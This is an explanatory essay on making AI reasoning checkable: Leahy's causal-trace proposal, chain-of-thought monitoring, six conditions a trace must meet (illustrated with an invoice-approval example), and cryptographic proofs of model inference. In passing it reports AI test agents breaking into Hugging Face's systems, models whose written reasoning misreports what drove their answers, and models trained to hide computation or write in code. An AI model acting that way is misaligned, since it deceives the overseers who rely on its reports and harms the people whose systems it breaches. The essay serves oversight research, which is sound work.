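# Fully verifiable traces of AI reasoning and the case for shrinking the black box

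## The idea of a checkable record of a model's reasoning

A verifiable trace is a record of the reasoning or computation by which an AI system reached an output, in a form that a person or a program can check step by step. Some AI safety researchers want systems to deliver such a record with every answer, because nobody, including the engineers who build the leading systems, can explain in detail how those systems produce their outputs. The unexplained part of a system is called the black box, or the opaque part, and people who ask for traces often also propose building systems in which that part is smaller.

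### How a language model produces text

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is built around a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of stored numbers called weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed list. The network converts the tokens into rows of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and recombines the output of the previous one. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, change with the input.

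Each pass through the stack gives every token in the list a probability of coming next. A small surrounding program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred passes. Because the draw involves chance, asking the same question twice can produce two different answers.

An automatic procedure sets the network's weights. In the first and longest phase of training, it goes through an enormous body of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely.

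A language model asked for 17 times 24 may write 408 at once, or it may first write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. The working written before the answer is called a chain of thought. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, describes it as a scratch pad on which the model can pass notes to itself. Most current language models are transformers, networks in which numbers travel only upward through the layers during a pass, so only a limited number of computing steps can follow one another before a token comes out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that an upper layer's result in a transformer can get back to the lower layers only through the text. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow in one pass must therefore run partly through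 the written tokens.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests, and makes many attempts, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. The program scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token sequences that led to correct answers more probable. Because the score in this basic scheme depends only on the answer, reasoning that helps to get the answer right becomes more frequent, whether or not a human reader could follow it. Process supervision, an alternative, also scores the steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says this might improve safety, but warns that training on the chain of thought could also make the text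 less useful for monitoring the model.

### What makes the box black

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read every weight and activation, but has no explanation of what the numbers mean. The term "black box" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that something is hidden.

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (June 2023), Connor Leahy, co-founder and then chief executive of the AI alignment company Conjecture, told the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, that neural networks are more like something "grown" than ordinary programs are. Somebody wrote each line of an ordinary program and can say what it is for, whereas a neural network's training procedure searches for a program that works, and nobody designs the one it finds. Leahy said he could not actually explain why a GPT model had produced a particular sentence, or go in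 and patch the fault. Greenberg thought "no idea" exaggerated how little anyone understood, and Leahy amended it to "basically no idea".

Interpretability research tries to supply the missing account by working out what patterns of activations represent and how they lead to the output. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term white-box methods for techniques that examine a model's internal representations directly. Black-box methods use only the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. One white-box technique is the Jacobian lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

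Leahy's "basically no idea" is too strong for the end of 2026. Taylor and colleagues report that developers are starting to use some simple white-box techniques in production. But the hope of understanding a whole network has receded. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

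### Leahy's causal trace

In the same conversation, Leahy described what he wanted in place of a black box. He imagined a user who cannot program asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for a program. The user has no way to tell whether the resulting code is what they asked for or whether part of it is malicious. If a visitor from the future brought a "GPT-17" and it produced some code, Leahy advised against running it, or at most running it with caution after a technically competent person had verified it.

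Leahy's alternative was a system that provides the program with a causal reasoning trace, showing which evidence the system used, what decisions it made on that evidence, and what reasoning led from there to the finished code. The user could "double-click" on any part of the trace to ask why the system made a decision, which fact it cited, or what logical step it took, and keep asking until nothing was left unexplained. The hypothetical system was a cognitive emulation, Conjecture's name for AI that solves problems the way humans do, with as little unexplained computation as possible. Leahy insisted on the word "system" because he meant software with neural networks among its parts, rather than one large network.

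He did not say where the double-clicking should end for someone who cannot read code. An explanation that ends at the behaviour of a particular function can be checked, but this user would have to rely on another person or a checking program to do it. The example therefore requires a capable checker as well as a trace.

Leahy contrasted the causal trace with the explanations GPT-4 could already give of its code. The model would produce a plausible story, but if the user deleted it and asked again, the model would often give a completely different one. He saw no reason to think either story was causally connected to what the network had done, and he held that GPT-4 has no access to its own internal processing. A model generates an explanation token by token, like any other text, and because it has learned from human writing, it tends to produce text that looks like a good explanation. Neither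 training it to predict the next token nor rewarding it for correct answers requires the explanation to match the activations that produced the code.

The regeneration test supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than the one Leahy drew. Two accounts in different words may both be true, since random token sampling would vary the wording of even an accurate report. If the accounts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the user knows that the method for getting explanations is unreliable, though not which explanation is wrong. Later researchers ran controlled tests and found cases in which written reasoning misreports what influenced the answer.

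### The computer as an existence proof

Leahy granted that a full causal trace sounded horribly complicated and perhaps impossible, but he thought the computer in front of him showed that it was possible. He did not know how all of it worked, but he argued that an unbroken chain of human reasoning explained why it did, since otherwise nobody could have built it. Tens of thousands of people at Apple, the chipmaker TSMC, the assembler Foxconn and elsewhere had to coordinate, and they could only do so through thoughts that one person can communicate to another. In principle, he could ask an Apple engineer for the processor's blueprint, read a book on transistor physics, and go through the operating system's source code. He said that "no step along this chain is superhuman", though following all of it would be a massive amount of work that nobody would want to do in every case.

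This seems sound as an existence proof that engineering at the level of a modern computer can proceed entirely by steps that some human can follow. It does not establish that a neural network that designs an equally good processor proceeds by such steps, and Leahy did not claim that it does. He said that a hive mind, or a species whose children inherit their parents' memories, might do science by leaps that no one could teach to a human, and he expected neural networks to learn similarly alien leaps unless somebody built them not to. The argument is therefore a reason to build systems differently, but it gives little hope of extracting a trace from a network that already exists.

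The example also somewhat overstates how accessible the reasoning is. The chain of reasoning behind a laptop is spread across thousands of people and filing systems, and Leahy's check depends, as he noted in passing, on the engineer's cooperation. For a user deciding whether to run a new program this afternoon, it isn't enough that every link in the chain exists somewhere.

Greenberg raised a different difficulty. Scientists often reach ideas through intuitive leaps rather than step-by-step logic, pursuing something that excites them without quite being able to say why. Others can audit their work only later, when they defend the idea by running the experiment, showing that it holds, and letting colleagues inspect the result.

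Leahy largely agreed. He pictured the making of a computer as a huge graph of causes in which some nodes are "horrifically complicated", the ones where fast, intuitive thinking happens. Reproducing those nodes cleanly might take a fifty-year research project. He thought language models already capture most of what is needed there, which was why his design included neural networks. His reply to Greenberg concerned what passes between the nodes. Intuition, he said, consists of a vast number of tiny rules of thumb in a high-dimensional space, which people cannot pass directly to colleagues. They have to compress it into language, which has far fewer dimensions. He argued that any method science uses to coordinate must work through language, and so must be fairly simple.

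To support this, he pointed to human limits. People hold about seven things in short-term memory and reach for paper when a sum has more than five digits, so much of what looks like individual brilliance happens outside the brain, in tools and institutions. He added that he was not certain the approach would work.

The reply keeps the idea of a trace but accepts that part of the reasoning goes unrecorded. If the intuitive nodes stay opaque, the trace records only what went into and came out of each one, and the checker has to judge the output on its merits. This loses little when the output is a claim that others can test independently, such as a conjecture that comes with a proof, but more when it is a judgement about which evidence deserves weight, because the grounds for that judgement stay inside the node.

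Leahy wanted both a justification for believing that the program is the one the user requested and a history of the thoughts that led to it. Greenberg's description of science also shows that these are separate. A scientist's published defence gives the justification but may contain almost nothing of the history, and the result is no worse for that. A user who only wants a working program could be content with a justification, but someone who wants to know whether the system had another aim needs the history.

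The argument from language also depends on having no other channel, as is the case for humans. Neural networks can exchange activations directly, and Leahy acknowledged that an algorithm that passed these high-dimensional objects around its entire graph might do science perfectly well, though not as humans do it. Builders of a traceable system would therefore have to impose the narrow channel on purpose.

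### Bounded, not aligned

Greenberg asked how this would lead to safety if it all worked. Leahy answered that it "does not give you alignment" but does give you a bounded system. An aligned system, as he used the term, reliably does what its user wants even when the user makes a mistake. In his example, an aligned system asked to shoot its user in the foot refuses and brings flowers, while a cognitive emulation given the same request "takes off the whole leg". In the post introducing the design, Conjecture likewise described its aim as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences), and conceded in a footnote that a malicious or negligent user could still do great damage.

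"Bounded" meant that the system stays within what humans can do. If the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented a technology, a cognitive emulation could not either. Leahy thought such a system would still be immensely useful, particularly for research on alignment, which he said he did not know how to achieve. He also thought it brittle, because it would no longer be bounded if someone put a loop around it and told it to build nanotechnology. Removing the safeguards would often make the system stronger, which gives people a motive to remove them. He wanted any such system to be protected by the security of a nation state and to come with a thick manual of things not to do with it.

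A trace does not prevent harm by itself, since a system could leave a perfect account of a harmful act. In Leahy's scheme, the design must restrain the system by permitting only human kinds of steps, and the trace lets somebody confirm that the system has kept to them. Even then, limiting the kind of step does not limit the total effect. Leahy wanted cognitive emulation to give its user something like a thousand minds of human ability rather than one mind a thousand times smarter. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience would probably be enough to destroy the world. He sees cognitive emulation as different because it is not an agent. It has no aims, and a human supplies the will. Safety therefore depends largely on that human. Leahy has since moved towards politics, and ControlAI, which campaigns for a global ban on superintelligent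 AI, names him as its US Director.

### Three records that exist today

Developers have three kinds of record that could serve as a trace, though they do not ship causal traces in Leahy's sense. The most familiar is the model's written reasoning, which is easy to collect and mostly in ordinary language. Taylor and colleagues call it the most informative signal now available for monitoring. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers invest in reading it, but warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that the opportunity might not last. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

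A record of a network's activations includes everything the network computed. With the weights and the input, an engineer can reproduce the arithmetic behind every token. But the record is hard to interpret, because it consists of numbers that interpretability research has only begun to decode. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the word "activation" does not appear in the 91-page report by METR, one of the investigating organisations.

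The remaining candidate is the log of a program that calls a model many times. An early example was AutoGPT, which Leahy had tried before the interview. He gave it the goal of doing some impressive piece of science. The program had GPT-4 write a to-do list, then fed the first item back as a new prompt. GPT-4 wrote a search query, the program ran the search and pasted the results into the next prompt, and GPT-4 picked a link to open. Useful findings went into a memory file, and by default Leahy had to approve each command. The log shows every prompt, reply and action in order. Each call to the model remains opaque, but what passes from one call to the next is text. The log is therefore the nearest thing in practice to Leahy's graph of intuitive nodes joined by language. Even so, he told Greenberg that he expected the world to end through systems like AutoGPT.

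## What a fully verifiable trace would have to satisfy

Leahy could not tell from AutoGPT's log whether the search results justified the next action, or whether GPT-4 picked that action because of them. Researchers who call a trace verifiable often have only one or two such checks in mind. A fully verifiable trace would have to be authentic, valid, grounded, faithful, complete and legible.

### The six conditions

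A trace is authentic if it is an unaltered record of the run that took place. A checker can't establish this from the trace alone, and has to control the computer that kept the record, trust whoever does, or have some way of detecting changes. Even an accurate summary is not authentic, and some products show users a summary of the model's written reasoning instead of the original. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) assesses several models using their original reasoning text, so it includes only models for which that text could be obtained.

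A trace is valid if each step follows from the steps and premises it cites. A program can check this for arithmetic and formal logic. For a legal argument or a diagnosis, someone who knows the subject has to check it, and competent people may disagree.

The premises are grounded if each one matches a source that the checker can consult without relying on the model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a format in which the model cites passages of evidence for every claim. A separate verifier labels each claim as entailed by the evidence, contradicted by it, absent from it or unverifiable, and only verified steps go into the answer. The checker then trusts the source instead of the model, so a grounded premise can still be false if the source is wrong.

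A trace is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that caused the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) proposes replacing a statement in the trace with its opposite and treating the statement as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. This test can miss a real cause when either of two reasons would have been enough on its own. Checking faithfulness therefore requires experiments on the model or an examination of its activations, not just a reading of the trace. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human readers can judge only plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

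A complete trace includes everything that mattered to the output. Checking this means looking for influences the trace does not mention, which again takes experiments and good guesses about what to try.

Finally, a trace is legible if its intended checkers can understand it with the time and resources available to them. We can test this by giving checkers some traces with planted errors and measuring how many they catch and how long they take. Asking whether they found the trace convincing would not measure legibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise argues that explanations in general should be judged by how well the user understands the model's reasoning.

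### One invoice, six failures

Suppose a company uses a language model to approve invoices. A supplier bills 1,180 for goods priced at 1,000 plus 18% tax, and the model approves the payment with this trace:

1. The invoice lists a net price of 1,000 and a total of 1,180. (Source: the invoice.)
2. The purchase order lists a net price of 1,000 for the same goods. (Source: the purchase order.)
3. The tax rate for these goods is 18%. (Source: the tax authority's table.)
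4. 18% of 1,000 is 180. (From lines 1 and 3.)
5. 1,000 plus 180 is 1,180, which matches the total on the invoice. (From lines 1 and 4.)
6. Company rules allow payment if the price matches the order and the total is correct, so approve. (Source: the payment rules. From lines 1, 2 and 5.)

All six conditions hold. The log preserves the lines as the model wrote them, and the quotations match the documents. The model would have refused if the price, the rate or the total had been wrong, and nothing else affected its decision. A clerk can check the whole trace in a minute.

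Now suppose the log is lost, and an administrator types out the six lines from memory of how the model usually works. By luck, the lines are all correct, including the reason the model approved the invoice. The trace still meets the other five conditions, but it is not authentic. If the clerk accepts it, the administrator can later type the same lines for an invoice that the model refused or never processed.

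In an example of an invalid trace, the supplier bills 1,190. Line 1 gives that total correctly, line 4 reads "18% of 1,000 is 190", and line 5 gives the resulting total of 1,190. The trace is faithful because the model did make this mistake and approved the invoice as a result, causing the company to overpay by 10.

Groundedness fails if the tax table lists 12% for these goods and the model misreads it as 18%. Every later step follows from the wrong rate, so the company pays 180 in tax instead of 120. A program that checks only the arithmetic finds nothing wrong.

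Faithfulness is the hardest condition to break on its own, because a false reason usually replaces a true one, which also leaves the trace incomplete. That would happen if the model approved the invoice only because it came from a familiar supplier, then wrote six lines that had played no part in the decision. A trace can be unfaithful but complete if the model checks the tax and the total but ignores the purchase order. Line 2 is still true, and the trace includes everything that affected the decision, but it also presents the price comparison as a reason when it played no part. This payment is correct, but if the supplier later charges 1,500 for goods ordered at 1,000, the overcharge could go unnoticed because the clerk has read the traces, believes the model compares prices, and has stopped checking them.

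In the incomplete version, all six lines contributed to the approval, but so did the supplier's name. If a stranger had sent an identical invoice, the model would have referred it to a member of staff. A fraudster could exploit this by copying a familiar supplier's letterhead and inserting a different bank account. The clerk could not tell from the trace that the name had affected the decision and needed checking.

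The trace becomes illegible if the model writes the same six statements in abbreviations the clerk cannot decode, or spreads them over 4,000 lines of formal arithmetic. The clerk then either signs without reading, which lets an error in any line through, or spends longer on the trace than it would take to process the invoice by hand.

If the trace is invalid or ungrounded, the company loses money on this invoice. In the other four cases the invoice is fine, and the damage comes later, when somebody relies on a check that doesn't exist. Valid steps and grounded premises justify this payment, but an auditor deciding whether to trust the model with the next thousand invoices also needs a record of how it reached its decision.

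Real models can also fail in these separate ways. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small reasoning model to have particular faults. One version received the answer in the question and learned to write a derivation anyway, so the derivation could not have been the source of the answer. Another learned to write its working in a fixed code, illegible to an ordinary reader. They trained a third on reasoning copied from unrelated tasks, so that any useful computation had to happen without appearing in the text, which made the trace incomplete and hardly faithful.

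The conditions are logically independent, but a failure of one can be evidence about another. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The model reached the right answer despite the written error, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

### Four hard cases

The company might keep a log of every activation instead of the six lines. The log would be authentic, and as complete as a record of one run can be, but no clerk could find the tax rate in it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects understanding with compression. On this view, a good explanation is much shorter than the data and lets people reproduce or predict it. Being short isn't enough, though, since a zip file is shorter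 than the original and no easier to understand. Legibility also depends on the checker and the question, so anyone who calls a trace legible has to name both. A program could use the activation log to confirm that certain arithmetic took place, but a clerk couldn't use it to learn why the model approved the invoice.

A model can guess that a theorem is true and then search until it finds a proof that a proof-checking program accepts. The proof is valid, and it is grounded if it starts from axioms that mathematicians accept, but it is not a faithful account of how the model made the guess. That does not matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Whether the proof is faithful also depends on which output it is supposed to explain. If the system withholds every answer until the checker has accepted a proof, the proof is the reason the user received the answer,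 even though it played no part in the guess.

An experienced accountant who approved the same invoice could sincerely explain why, but her explanation would be faithful only if it were also correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that psychologists have documented cases in which people's introspective reports do not match the processes that governed their behaviour. Her explanation is also reconstructed from memory, so it is not authentic. Her employer accepts it anyway, because a colleague can redo the sum and look up the rate. The six conditions therefore require more of a model than companies require of their staff. Scale is probably the best reason for the difference, because a model's hidden habit recurs wherever anyone runs it and so can affect far more invoices than one accountant's would.

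The last case is a true summary: "The price matched the order and the tax was right, so the model approved." It is faithful but not an authentic record of the run, although the company could keep the original alongside it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake this sort of omission for unfaithfulness. A network's computation is spread over many numbers, so any linear account of it loses detail, and a missing factor does not show that the stated ones are false. The summary would be complete for a manager who wants to know why the supplier got paid, but not for an auditor who wants to know which tax rate the model applied.

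### Complete for what purpose?

Taken literally, "nothing that mattered" would rule out everything except the activation log, because a great many of a network's activations shift the probability of the next token at least slightly. Somebody has to decide which differences count. One way to make this exact is to take the facts listed in the trace, a range of situations that the checker cares about, and a tolerance ε. The trace is complete for that purpose if, for any two situations x and y in the range that agree on all the listed facts,

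|P(approve in x) − P(approve in y)| ≤ ε.

For the model that favours familiar suppliers, the six lines may be complete if the range contains only familiar suppliers. If the range also includes unfamiliar ones, two invoices can match on all six lines while one has an approval probability near 1 and the other near 0, so the same trace is incomplete. The definition can't be applied until someone specifies the range and the tolerance, and both depend on the purpose. Without a purpose, the only natural choice is to include every situation and tolerate no difference, which leads back to the activation log.

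Published definitions of completeness also depend on a purpose, which they usually leave unstated. Barez and colleagues require a trace to disclose all the "relevant" causal aspects, but say it need not match the internal computation one to one. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a chain of thought is complete if the prompt provides little additional information about the answer once the chain of thought is known. Researchers still have to choose how much counts as "little" and which prompts to test. Chang and Chang (2026) are more explicit about purpose in *TRACE*. They propose a format for recording what a system claimed, on what evidence, what it tested and what is still missing, and would judge each record by what its users can do with it. They compare it to a flight recorder, which does not fly the aircraft but lets investigators analyse an accident. They have specified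 an evaluation of the format but not yet run it.

How coarse a trace may be also depends on the reader. Emmons and colleagues measure coverage by asking whether someone with the user's expertise could reach the same output from the trace without adding non-trivial reasoning. By this standard, lines 4 and 5 of the invoice trace could be merged, since any clerk can do both sums at once. "Everything is in order, so approve" would be too coarse, because the clerk would have to repeat the whole check.

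Zaman and Srivastava similarly suggest that a trace has enough detail if an observer could reproduce the prediction from it. They acknowledge that such a trace may still omit a cue in the prompt that influenced the model. The six lines omit the familiar supplier, for example, yet anyone reading them would predict approval. Šekrst and Geld extend this point to natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A successful rebuild shows that the description contained enough information to identify the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

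Being able to reproduce the output is therefore a reasonable minimum for a justification, but too weak for a history. A step in a history is too large if it hides a choice the checker might want to contest. For example, "The tax is correct" hides the choice of rate. Leahy's intuitive nodes also fail this test.

### What published definitions cover

Researchers use the word "faithful" in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many confuse faithfulness to the user's input, which is closer to groundedness, with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is procedurally sound, causally relevant and complete. By that definition, the trace in which 18% of 1,000 comes to 190 is unfaithful, even though it shows the clerk exactly where the model went wrong.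 The later version of their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), has four requirements and acknowledges that a model can itself reason incorrectly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates factual correctness from faithfulness, which seems better because fixing a calculation error is different from fixing a false account of a correct calculation.

Some tests with "faithful" or "trustworthy" in their names check only the written argument. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a "proof-faithfulness audit" of a model's four attempts at each of 500 logic problems. A theorem prover checked whether the assertions in the successful attempts followed from the problem's facts. A model that guessed the answer and then wrote a correct derivation would pass.

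Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, calls an explanation trustworthy if an independent executor can recover the correct answer from its steps without seeing the problem. The steps must not contain the answer or any intermediate values. On school arithmetic problems, the executor confirmed an average of 98.1% of the answers the model had got right. The figure fell to 38.5% on questions that required facts from several documents. Yang attributes the drop to the need to look up facts that the steps alone cannot supply.

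Other researchers separate the conditions more carefully. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that the answer depends on from reasoning explicit enough to lead an outside verifier to the same answer. They observe that either can occur without the other, and propose a numerical measure of each. Emmons and colleagues score legibility and coverage separately, so a text in a language the user cannot read can still get full marks for coverage. With a language model as the grader, all five models they tested averaged above 95% on both measures. This is encouraging, but they counted only correct answers to hard problems and did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor.

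*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines trustworthy reasoning as interpretable, faithful and reliable. A reliable model, in this sense, assesses its own steps and gives a well-calibrated estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is useful, but a single trace cannot have it because it is a property of a model over many answers. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts written reasoning into explicit claims and transitions, then checks their logic with fixed rules and language models.

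*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) comes closest to auditing a trace as an accountant would. It uses a small language model to explain numerical estimates in education. The audit checks that the figures add up, that every number in the text can be traced to its source, that the cited factors are the influential ones, and that the recommended action is right.

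| Work | Its term | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | faithful | valid, faithful, complete |
| *Faithfulness as Information Flow* | faithful | faithful; complete with respect to the prompt |
| Yu and colleagues | causally important, verifiable | faithful, legible; complete in part |
| Emmons and colleagues | legibility, coverage | legible; complete as a justification |
| Sun and colleagues | trustworthy | faithful, complete, legible; valid by the model's own assessment |
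| Yang | trustworthy | valid, judged by the result |
| *VeryTrace* | verified | valid |
| *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning* | faithful | valid, grounded, faithful |
| Chang and Chang | auditable | valid, grounded; authentic in part, since revisions do not overwrite earlier entries |

None of these definitions covers all six conditions. They most often omit authenticity, probably because researchers, unlike an AI company's customers, usually run the models themselves and already hold the original record.

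### Why "fully" is a limit

A checker can sometimes settle validity, as with the sum in line 4. Faithfulness and completeness are harder to check because they concern what the model would have done in other situations, and nobody can try them all. Suppose testers hold the six listed facts fixed, vary everything else at random in 3,000 trials, and find that the decision never changes. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of change is below about one in a thousand. This bound is useful, but it applies only to cases like those the testers drew, and a fraudster would search deliberately for exceptions.

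Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They argue that an explanation approximates a model's reasoning and so loses information, which means the two must diverge on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness instead, by model and task or by region of the input space. Their argument concerns explanation methods applied across many inputs, so it does not rule out a faithful trace of a single run. It is also weaker for a system in which every step is explicit, because the trace can then be the computation itself.

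The conditions also conflict. Adding the supplier's name to the invoice trace takes only one line and supplies a missing influence, but if the company kept adding influences, the trace would eventually be as hard for the clerk to check as the activation log. A useful claim about a system would therefore include its limits. For example, the company might claim that, for invoices from familiar suppliers, a clerk can check the trace in a minute and unlisted factors change the decision in fewer than one case in a thousand.

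A trace can also include a measure of what it leaves out. In the audit of educational estimates, the baseline, the cited contributions and a residual must add up to the stated estimate, so a reader can see from the residual how much the cited factors leave unexplained. There is no comparable way to calculate what is missing from reasons written in English, because they are not numbers that add up to a total.

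## Checking the record and its steps from outside the model

The clerk in the invoice example could not tell the administrator's retyped lines from the original log, because both are only text. Customers of a hosted language model have the same problem. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that they cannot tell which model wrote a reply, whether the provider substituted a cheaper version with more coarsely rounded weights, or whether it cut the answer short. What the provider asserts is that

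y = F(W, x, r),

where W stands for the weights, x for the prompt, r for the seed that fixes the random draws, and y for the text that came out. Any written reasoning is part of y, so evidence for the equation is also evidence that the chain of thought is authentic.

### Running the model again

The simplest check is to run the same weights on the same prompt with the same seed and compare the texts. The texts often differ, even though a computer repeats its random draws exactly when it starts from the same seed. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, because rounding removes each 4, but to 1,010 if the two 4s are added first. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long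 sums among many units working in parallel, and the split depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards continues from a different text.

Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, but they then lose much of the parallel processing that makes GPUs fast. *LLM-42* avoids most of that slowdown by generating text the fast way and then replaying it through the same model in blocks of fixed size, where the order never changes. The user receives only tokens that match, and after a mismatch the system goes back and corrects the text. *MarginGate* (2026) re-checks only the steps where the leading candidates are nearly tied. Re-checking 18.56% of steps made the output of Llama-3.1-8B exactly repeatable, and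 15.05% was enough for Qwen2.5-14B. Both results are for greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, and random draws may need a different method.

A checker can also accept the noise and measure it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the checker runs a trusted copy of the model with the provider's seed and scores how far the provider's tokens depart from the copy's. Within 300 tokens, a random reply from a version with weights rounded to 4 bits looked more suspicious than a random honest reply more than 99.9% of the time. The same method should catch an edit that inserts a word the model would hardly ever have produced, though an edit that swaps one nearly tied token for another could pass as noise.

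All of this requires the checker to have the weights. An auditor might get them under a confidentiality agreement, but the customers of a company that keeps its weights secret will not.

### Proving a run without the weights

Hardware attestation is one way around this. A processor with a secure mode records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a key built into the chip. Solberg observes that the guarantee depends on trusting the hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could sign a false record.

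With a cryptographic proof, the checker relies on mathematics instead of that trust. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short string computed from them that nobody could feasibly reproduce from different weights. During the run, the provider's software records the intermediate numbers, about 600 billion for 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, and commits to those as well. To show that the numbers obey the network's arithmetic without making the checker redo it, the software treats them as values of polynomials and expresses the claim that every step is correct as an equation between polynomials. If any step is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, and different polynomials of low degree agree at only a minute fraction of points. Comparing the two sides at a random point therefore almost always exposes the error. Solberg calculates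 that the chance of a false claim passing any one round of the check is at most 2^−103, or about 1 in 10^31.

The proof also needs arithmetic that gives the same result every time, so its builders replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version and the original had the same most probable token at 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics. The proof is therefore about a slightly different model, and it is useful to the customer only if the provider serves that model.

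The time needed to prove a model's inference has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg reports the figures for Sable and FlashProve, a system Anthropic developed at about the same time.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
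| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | about 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 | about 18.8 MB | yes |

The rows are not directly comparable because, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, so Solberg intends Sable for models with public weights. In FlashProve, one commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit.

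A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to compute as the text itself, and one for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. This seems affordable for an auditor who checks a sample of decisions, but expensive for every message in a chat service. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* needs far less computation because it checks only some of the activations. The provider commits to all of them, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along selected paths through the network. The check would miss a change confined to the unrevealed activations.

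Sable also ties the random seed to a number that the customer supplies, so the provider cannot generate ten chains of thought and hand over the one that looks best. With such a proof, the clerk would know that the model wrote the six lines, but an incorrect line such as "18% of 1,000 is 190" would still pass.

### Certificates and Lean's small kernel

We can check that a step is valid without knowing where it came from. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because multiplying them confirms it, whether they came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. A formal proof is a certificate for claims that no single calculation can settle.

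Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write such proofs. Every statement in Lean is a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Suppose h is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A. Lean treats h as a function that turns proofs of A into proofs of B, so the expression "h a" is a proof of B. To check it, a program only has to confirm that a has the type that h accepts. The proof of a deep theorem contains an enormous number of these expressions nested inside one another, and the program checks each one.

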